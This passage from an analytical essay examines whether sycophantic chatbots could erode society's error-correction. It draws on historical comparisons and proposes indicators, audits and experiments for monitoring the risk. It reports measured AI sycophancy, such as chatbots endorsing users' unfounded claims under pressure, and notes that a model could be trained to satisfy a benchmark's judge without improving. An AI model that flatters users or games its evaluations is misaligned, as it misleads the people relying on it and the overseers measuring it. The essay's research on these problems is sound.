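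This is the closest of these historical comparisons to AI validation, but the flattery wasn't randomly assigned. Park and colleagues adjusted for many other explanations, including narcissism and what colleagues privately thought of the executive's ability, but could still have missed something. The comparison is also limited because a company's board can see the accounts and the share price, and can replace an executive who won't change course. Most chatbot users have no one with that power over them, for example when a chatbot supports a bad decision about their marriage.

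### Communities that lost a newspaper

When a newspaper closes, a community loses someone who looked for errors. This loss doesn't involve flattery, so the comparison applies to the later steps in the feared effects of AI, in which institutions weaken and mistakes last longer.

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, measured how losing a daily newspaper affected local governments' borrowing costs. These governments borrow by selling municipal bonds, and investors demand a higher yield, or return, from those they consider riskier. They examined 204 US counties where the number of daily papers fell between 1996 and 2015. From three years after the loss, yields on new bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than they would otherwise have been. For revenue bonds, which are repaid from the income of a single project such as a hospital, the increase was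 10.6 basis points. Ten extra basis points on a typical $65 million issue cost about $650,000 over ten years.

A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and make lending riskier, so Gao and colleagues checked whether this explained the rise in yields. Yields rose more in counties that lost a paper than in similar neighbouring counties that kept theirs. A closure had no significant effect in counties that started with more than three papers. The researchers also used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, to identify closures that had little to do with the local economy. Yields rose after those closures too. Governments in counties that lost a paper also spent more on wages and ran larger deficits, which suggests that officials became less careful with money.

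The effect was real but modest. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extrapolates it to every area of the United States without adequate local news. The $1.1 billion total is much less certain than the original estimate, because Gao and colleagues excluded counties that never had a daily paper during their study period. Those counties may never have had the scrutiny that others lost.

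Court records show a similar pattern. CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025) describes a study of 65 major US dailies that closed between 1996 and 2018. Federal corruption charges rose by 6.9% in the affected districts, compared with districts that kept their papers, and the researchers found the same in Brazil. The increase suggests that more officials took the risk once fewer people were watching, and that prosecutors still caught some of them. Charges count only detected corruption, so closures should have reduced them if newspapers had mainly helped prosecutors find it.

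Richter (2026), in *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers*, reports on other research linking the loss of local papers to weaker police accountability. But people don't always behave worse when a local paper closes. Cha, Chiou and Wu (2026), in *When the Watchdog Leaves, the Empire Shrinks*, found that after a paper closed near a company's headquarters, the company's chief executive made fewer and smaller acquisitions, including fewer of the kind that executives pursue for their own prestige. The researchers think concern for reputation explains this.

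If AI weakens newspapers, it will probably do so gradually and in many places at once, whereas these closures were sudden and local. A town that lost its paper still had prosecutors, lenders and regional journalists who were largely unaffected. A national decline could weaken them too, so the harm may be greater than the closures suggest. But a paper that loses a fifth of its readers still employs reporters, so that loss may do less than a fifth of the harm of a closure.

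### Critics silenced by force

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko dominated Soviet biology for decades with false theories of heredity. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how this happened even though other scientists saw the mistakes early. Lysenko claimed that chilling the seeds of winter crops before sowing them in spring would greatly increase yields. In 1929 leading experts advised testing the method thoroughly first, but in 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. By 1935 the method had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

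Affirmation contributed to this success. Stalin already believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, and Lysenko's theory supported that belief. Lysenko also promised Stalin wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700–800. But the errors lasted because the state punished people who pointed them out. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison in 1943. At a meeting in August 1948, only eight of 56 speakers defended genetics, and Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his report. Several thousand people then lost their jobs or rank.

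Some plant breeders kept using genetic methods while claiming to follow Lysenko, so public agreement concealed what they knew. Nothing in the evidence on chatbots resembles the coercion that led them to do this. Someone reassured by a chatbot may ignore critics, but those critics remain free to persuade everyone else. Lysenko's career is therefore poor evidence about how AI validation might weaken society's ability to correct errors. It is more useful as evidence about recovery, because the false doctrine had lasting effects after its political support ended.

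### The filter bubble

The fear of "filter bubbles" was closer to the present one. In the 2010s, many people worried that by showing users what they liked, social media companies would surround them with their own opinions and divide society.

In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that most of what US adults saw on Facebook in 2020 came from sources that shared their politics, although little of it was political news. In an experiment with 23,377 users around that year's presidential election, they reduced content from these like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on users' hostility to the other side, the extremity of their views or their belief in false claims.

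Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* covers related experiments. In one, users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Facebook's algorithm. In another, people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Neither change measurably reduced polarisation.

Critics objected that Meta changed its algorithm partway through the experiment on the order of posts. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. For much of the experiment, the researchers were therefore comparing posts in time order with an altered algorithm, and the usual one may have spread more misinformation. This objection weakens conclusions about Facebook's normal feed, but it doesn't explain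 why leaving the site altogether had so little effect on polarisation.

The experiments were also short. In the illustrative model, suppose r had been 7% for long enough that the stock had reached 1,429 errors. Restoring r to 10% for three months would remove only about 11 of them, or 0.7%. An experiment of that length could completely remove the cause of a slow decline and still show almost no effect. The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so the experiments could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. In a commentary in *Nature*, Garcia interpreted the results as showing the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by altering feeds, which is a narrower claim than saying that feeds never polarised anyone.

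Still, the results count against the large, rapid effects that many people had feared, and they give us reason not to infer harm from exposure alone. A company can show people agreeable material for years without changing their political views much. Chatbots might have stronger effects because they respond to the user's own claims and can answer doubts as they arise, whereas much of a Facebook feed has nothing to do with politics.

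### What could make harm last

A temporary decline could have permanent effects if it interrupted training. When Lysenko lost government support in 1964, genetics returned to Soviet teaching, but his followers still ran agricultural faculties and trained new supporters. The official who had chaired the 1948 meeting headed the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Borinskaya and colleagues say that a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

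Skilled checkers could become scarce without any coercion. Referees learn partly by writing reports and seeing what other referees noticed, and reporters learn by covering routine council meetings. If AI did this work for ten years and institutions then wanted people to do it again, they could hire beginners immediately but would have to wait for them to gain experience.

The newspaper studies give some evidence that replacing a lost institution is difficult. Gao and colleagues identified 42 counties that gained a newspaper. Yields there fell by only about one basis point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the new papers were smaller than the ones that had closed, so their arrival did not truly reverse the closures. News websites did not fill the gap either. George Mason University (2024) reports that 352 of them had no effect on the number of corruption cases. Brad Greenwood,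 one of the researchers, suggests that the old papers were effective because they made misconduct a matter of public discussion, which requires an audience as well as reporters.

Audiences may be hard to win back. *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (Dudley, 2026) describes research in which people who lost their local paper turned to more partisan sources. They also read less mainstream national news, so losing one check apparently led them to use others less.

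Individuals could lose skills too. An adult who stops checking claims can start again, perhaps a little less skillfully, but a student who never learned how to check has no earlier skill to recover. In the knowledge-collapse model, such a loss can sustain itself, though nobody has yet tested the model's main assumption.

AI could also preserve its influence by learning from people it has already influenced, as in the lock-in model, although the evidence from real chats is still weak. Developers could make such harm easier to reverse by keeping older human writing and recording which later text AI produced. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell whether an opinion is widely held or repeats an earlier model's output.

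### What could reverse it

Users may learn to discount flattery, and frequent AI users responded somewhat better to a chatbot's advice in one experiment. But among the chief executives, flattery was still associated with overconfidence, despite their long experience of people who wanted something from them. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are less cynical about flattery aimed at themselves than about flattery aimed at others. Someone could therefore know that chatbots flatter people and still believe that their own business plan deserved the praise.

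Developers can repair an AI model quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but people would still have to find the papers, policies and habits that resulted from its bad advice. In the illustrative model, if r returned to 10% after a period at 7%, half of the extra errors would remain seven years later, and clearing 90% of them would take 23 years.

Competition helps if it provides independent checks. When a newspaper closed, borrowing costs did not rise where several others remained, presumably because their reporters continued to watch the same officials. Several chatbots give less protection than several newsrooms if the chatbots tend to make the same errors, and competition has not made chatbots neutral so far.

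When institutions fail, others can take over their work, sometimes from an unexpected field. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Over the next two years, physics institutes began to house genetics laboratories. Physicists had the prestige to do this, and their own work did not depend on Lysenko's approval. Foreign geneticists had meanwhile continued their research, so Soviet biologists had sound work to build on. Recovery would be harder if every country had absorbed the same mistake from the same few AI systems, because there might be no such work to return to.

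The public can also rescue an institution if people notice the danger in time. In March 2021 *Northeast News*, a neighbourhood paper in Kansas City that had lost its main advertisers, printed a blank front page to show readers what they were about to lose. It then received enough donations to stay open, according to George Mason University. Readers get no such warning when a newspaper slowly drops its investigations.

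## Which indicators to monitor

A decline in error-correction could take decades to show fully, so researchers would need to start measuring before anyone is sure there is a problem. Someone already publishes a usable figure for most of the steps by which agreeable AI could lead to lasting errors, though usually for another purpose.

### How much flattery, and how many people hear it

Most tests of sycophancy score a single reply, but a chatbot that starts out frank may give in later. For *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who spent five messages pressing for the answer they wanted. For example, a team leader might insist, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Eight leading models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 scenarios, and 94% of the failures cited by the study's judge came after the first reply.

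These rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. The test is better for comparing models or tracking changes from year to year. Developers can measure sycophancy directly in real conversations. Anthropic's study of requests for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

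A single score can also mislead because researchers mean different things by sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that one test ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another ranks it as the least. The first measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, while the second measures behaviors such as validation in personal advice. In the paper's survey of 106 experts, about 94% thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism or a soothing tone counts. Monitors should therefore report each kind of sycophancy separately.

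They should also check whether less sycophantic models have become cold toward users. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, it mishandled what users said about their feelings or circumstances in 42% of cases, up from 5.5%. People who feel brushed off may take their questions to a more flattering chatbot.

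Developers can also train a model to pass a published test. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their AI judge's scores would learn to satisfy the judge without necessarily becoming less sycophantic. One remedy is to keep half the scenarios secret and replace them every year. If a model fails 10% of the published scenarios but 30% of equally hard secret ones, the 30% figure is more reliable.

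The harm also depends on how many people ask AI for advice and news. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey and Pew's survey of Americans provide baselines, but rising use supports the worry only if people also consult other people less. Both surveys could include questions about whom else people consulted before their last important decision and whether anyone disagreed with them. Adding these questions would be a cheap way to measure link 3 (contact with disagreement).

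### Whether people still change their minds

Nobody regularly publishes a measure of whether people revise their views when the evidence goes against them. Ibrahim and colleagues followed users of sycophantic AI for three weeks and found no increase in intellectual humility. But humility is an attitude, and people who think of themselves as humble may still ignore evidence.

A panel study could measure how much people revise their beliefs by testing the same people every few months. Suppose someone is 80% sure that crime in their city has risen, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if crime has fallen as if it has risen. Their confidence should drop to 50%. If it drops only to 70%, they have moved a third of the way, and researchers can track that fraction for years. The panel should also show people some worthless evidence, because otherwise someone who believes everything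 will look open-minded. People may learn what the researchers are looking for, so each round needs some new recruits.

The same panel could show whether falling polarisation reflects learning or shared error. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50, and two political camps estimate it at 30 and 60. If they later say 40 and 50, the gap has shrunk from 30 to 10 and both are closer to the truth. If they instead say 25 and 35, the gap is also 10, but both are further from the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this for their tasks with correct answers and found a modest gain in accuracy. Opinions on abortion or taxes can't be checked this way, so the panel also needs factual questions, including some whose answers will become known later.

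Forecasts are useful for this reason. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey of professional economic forecasters that goes back to 1968, long before chatbots, and the forecasting site Metaculus publishes its users' record. The panel could collect similar forecasts from the general public. Calibration is not enough, though, because someone who always predicts the long-run average can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. A recession or a pandemic can also worsen forecasters' records even if they reason as well as before.

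Forecasters who all consult AI may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But some overlap is unavoidable, because two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount however it lands. So a fair comparison would have people and AI models answer the same questions.

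### Mistakes that AI models share

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine AI models' judgments of how pairs of sentences were related with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors were so alike that the nine were worth only 2.18 independent judges; the corresponding human figure was 5.79. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and developers have since replaced several of the models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among newer models, with an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

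Correlation is a poor headline indicator, however, because it can rise while shared mistakes become rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their successors are each wrong 10% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.5, both are wrong on only 5.5%. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

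*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that comparing three or more models in pairs can't show how often they all fail on the same question. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair shares one mistake. All three may have failed on the same question, or each pair may have failed on a different one, so that at least one model was right on each question. The better indicator is therefore the share of questions that every leading model gets wrong. This share was 5.2% on one set of mathematics problems and zero on 130 graduate-level science questions, so monitors would have to keep the mix of subjects constant.

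Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no answer key. They ask two models, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that consistently accept only the false claim from two that are right.

### Referees, reporters and retractions

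For peer review, the most useful number is how many new problems a third referee adds. Gusev put it at 5.46 for ICLR 2027, below the range of 6.1 to 6.8 for 2020 to 2026. Only the 2026 and 2027 figures are directly comparable, because his data for those years contain reviews from an earlier stage, while the data for previous years contain final reviews. The number also depends on which AI model matches the criticisms, so anyone continuing the series should run each new matching model on the old reviews too.

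The Duke Reporters' Lab counts fact-checking projects worldwide. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 on 1 June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than twice as many as in 2016. Only ten opened in 2025, while more than 30 stopped publishing. Lost funding, rather than AI, could explain the decline, since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme that year. The count can also miss changes in how much each project does. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reports that the number of articles was falling too, although the American site The Dispatch says it still checks facts in articles that it doesn't label as fact-checks.

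Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* reports the equivalent of 7.8 full-time local journalists per 100,000 people in the United States, compared with 8.2 a year earlier and about 40 in 2002. The method changed in 2026, so the latest fall may not be real. The index covers all local journalists, so it could stay level even if editors moved reporters from investigations to routine news.

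Retractions are the hardest of these figures to interpret. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that journals had retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and that this share had doubled every 5.6 years since 1992. If that pre-ChatGPT trend continued, the share for papers published in 2027 would be about 0.25%, so a doubling between those years would not be evidence that AI had an effect.

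The increase in retractions could also be good news. The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates a symptom of a strained system* quotes Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, who says that fraud is now easier to find because more papers are online and tools for comparing images and text are better. One journal's clean-up can also distort the totals. According to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, the journal *Heliyon* retracted 24 articles in 2024 and 620 in 2025.

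Time to retraction can also mislead. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found medians ranging from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at the publisher PLoS. IEEE's speed is hard to assess because most of its notices give little or no explanation. A publisher's median will rise if it starts retracting ten-year-old frauds, even though it is correcting more errors than before. Conversely, any retraction of a paper from last year will look quick. A fairer measure is the share of each year's papers that journals correct or retract within two years. For social media, a baseline could be the 7.3 hours that a Community Note typically took to appear after someone first questioned a post.

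The table sets out the whole set, with the links numbered as in the original chain.

| Indicator | Who measures it | Latest value | Would support the worry | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in long conversations (link 1) | Academic team, once so far | 26–64% of hard scenarios | More failures on secret scenarios | Fewer failures, without more coldness |
| AI as a source of news and advice (link 1) | Reuters Institute and Pew | 10% use chatbots for news weekly; 20% of US adults use them for medical advice | Use grows and people consult others less | Use grows and people consult others as much as before |
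| Revision after contrary evidence (link 2) | Nobody | None | People move a smaller part of the way they should | They move as far as before, and ignore worthless evidence |
| Contact with disagreement (link 3) | Nobody | None | Fewer people hear an objection before deciding | As many or more do |
| New problems from a third referee (link 4) | One researcher, using public reviews | 5.46 at ICLR 2027 | Keeps falling | Recovers, or each referee finds more real problems |
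| Fact-checking projects and local reporters (link 4) | Duke Reporters' Lab; a US news coalition | 437 projects; 7.8 reporters per 100,000 people | Falls most where AI has taken most readers | Steadies as AI use grows |
| Time to correction or retraction (link 5) | Academic teams, using public databases | Median of about two years for papers | Known errors wait longer | Known errors wait less time |
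| Questions that all leading models get wrong (links 5 and 6) | Academic teams, irregularly | 0–5%, depending on the subject | Rises on a fixed mix of new questions | Falls |
| Calibration and accuracy of forecasts (link 6) | Philadelphia Fed; Metaculus | No single figure | Confidence rises faster than accuracy | Accuracy rises and errors stay varied |

No single indicator would show whether validation had caused a decline. The case that it had would be strongest if the early links in the chain worsened before the later ones, and if both were worst among the people and institutions that used the most agreeable AI.

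### More errors, or better detection?

In an invented example, a field publishes 10,000 papers a year. Within two years of publication, journals correct 60 of one year's papers and 120 of a later year's. To find out why the number doubled, experts audit 500 randomly chosen papers from each year.

| | First year | Later year, if detection improved | Later year, if errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
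| Papers corrected | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Papers with serious errors among 500 audited | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Estimated total among 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Share of faulty papers corrected | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The corrections look the same in both later years, but only the first of those years is an improvement. Auditors can tell the years apart because they examine papers nobody had complained about.

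Small audits measure error rates imprecisely. If 3% of papers have serious errors, a sample of 500 could easily contain anywhere from 8 to 22 such papers. Auditors would need about 5,300 papers from each year to reliably detect a rise from 3% to 4%.

Auditors also miss some errors, and researchers can estimate how many by planting known errors in copies of other papers. Suppose they plant 50 and the auditors find 40. If the auditors also find 80% of real errors, the 15 faulty papers they found in the first year imply about 19 in the sample and 375 in the whole field. The journals would then have corrected 16% of faulty papers, not 20%. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, especially if the same AI model invents them and helps look for them.

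Better tools could make a later audit find more errors even if the error rate in papers hadn't changed. Auditing both years' papers at the same time, in mixed order, with the same people and tools would fix this.

A cheaper method uses two auditors who work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first also found. The second auditor found half of the errors the first found, so if they work independently, 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be 30. But if both rely on the same chatbot, they might find 14 of the same errors. The same calculation then gives about 21, and the field appears to have fewer errors only because its auditors miss the same ones.

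Editors can also plant errors in manuscripts under review, with the authors' consent, and remove them before publication. This measures how well referees detect errors, regardless of how many real errors the manuscripts contain. Repeating this test every year would be the most direct way to measure whether peer review is getting weaker.

### How to find the cause

Even good indicators would show only that something had changed. To find out whether agreeable AI caused the change, researchers need to give similar groups of people more or less agreeable versions of an AI for months and compare the results.

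The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that this is feasible. Participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week and surveyed them weekly. A new version could randomly assign people to an AI that is either more or less sycophantic by default, and track whether they revise their views, seek advice from friends and accept criticism at work.

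The two groups could use the same underlying model with different instructions, so a difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to differences in the models' knowledge. Pulipaka and colleagues cut Gemini's sycophancy rate from 64% to 25%, without making it colder, by giving it standing instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations. Keeping participants is harder, since about 19% of those assigned had not completed the final survey after eight weeks. At that rate, only about a quarter would remain after a year.

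Studies that measure effects on institutions by assigning whole newsrooms or editorial teams need many more participants than studies that assign individuals, because members of a group resemble one another. With 50 people in each group and a correlation of only 0.05 between members, a study needs about three and a half times as many.

Staggered model releases would be cheaper. If a company gives an update to randomly chosen users first, researchers can compare them with those still waiting. The comparison is much weaker if paying customers get it first, because they already differ from other users. Because an update changes many things besides sycophancy, researchers would want several releases, some more sycophantic than their predecessors and some less, to see whether users' behaviour changes with sycophancy in both directions. A company could also leave a random 1% of users on the old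 model for six months.

Chatbot bans and rollbacks are natural experiments. Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. But a ban removes useful information along with the flattery, and some people get round it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update comes closer to isolating the effect of sycophancy, because users still had a chatbot. The faulty version lasted only days, though, so researchers can use its withdrawal to study immediate changes in what users wrote, but hardly any lasting effect on their habits.

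### What only AI companies know

Outsiders can test a chatbot, but only its developer can follow millions of real users from month to month. The developer also knows which version each person used, the results of trials before launch, and how much users' messages and clicks influenced the next model.

So far, companies mostly choose what to share, as Anthropic did when it opened its usage data to three outside institutions. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse. It covers only services designated by the European Commission, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and companies can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A narrower California law passed in 2025, SB 243, requires operators of companion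 chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports concern suicide prevention and would not provide information about false beliefs.

Chatbot companies could publish useful data without exposing anyone's conversations. Each quarter, a company could take a random sample of chats and report how often users stated a false belief, and how often the chatbot corrected, ignored or endorsed it. It could report health, politics and relationships separately. If it changed the classifier that labels the chats, it could run the new one on a stored sample from earlier years to keep the figures comparable. Outside auditors could check the classifier on a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share.

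One test of sycophancy can rank a model first and another can rank it last, so a law that only required companies to "report sycophancy" would let each company choose the test on which it looked best.
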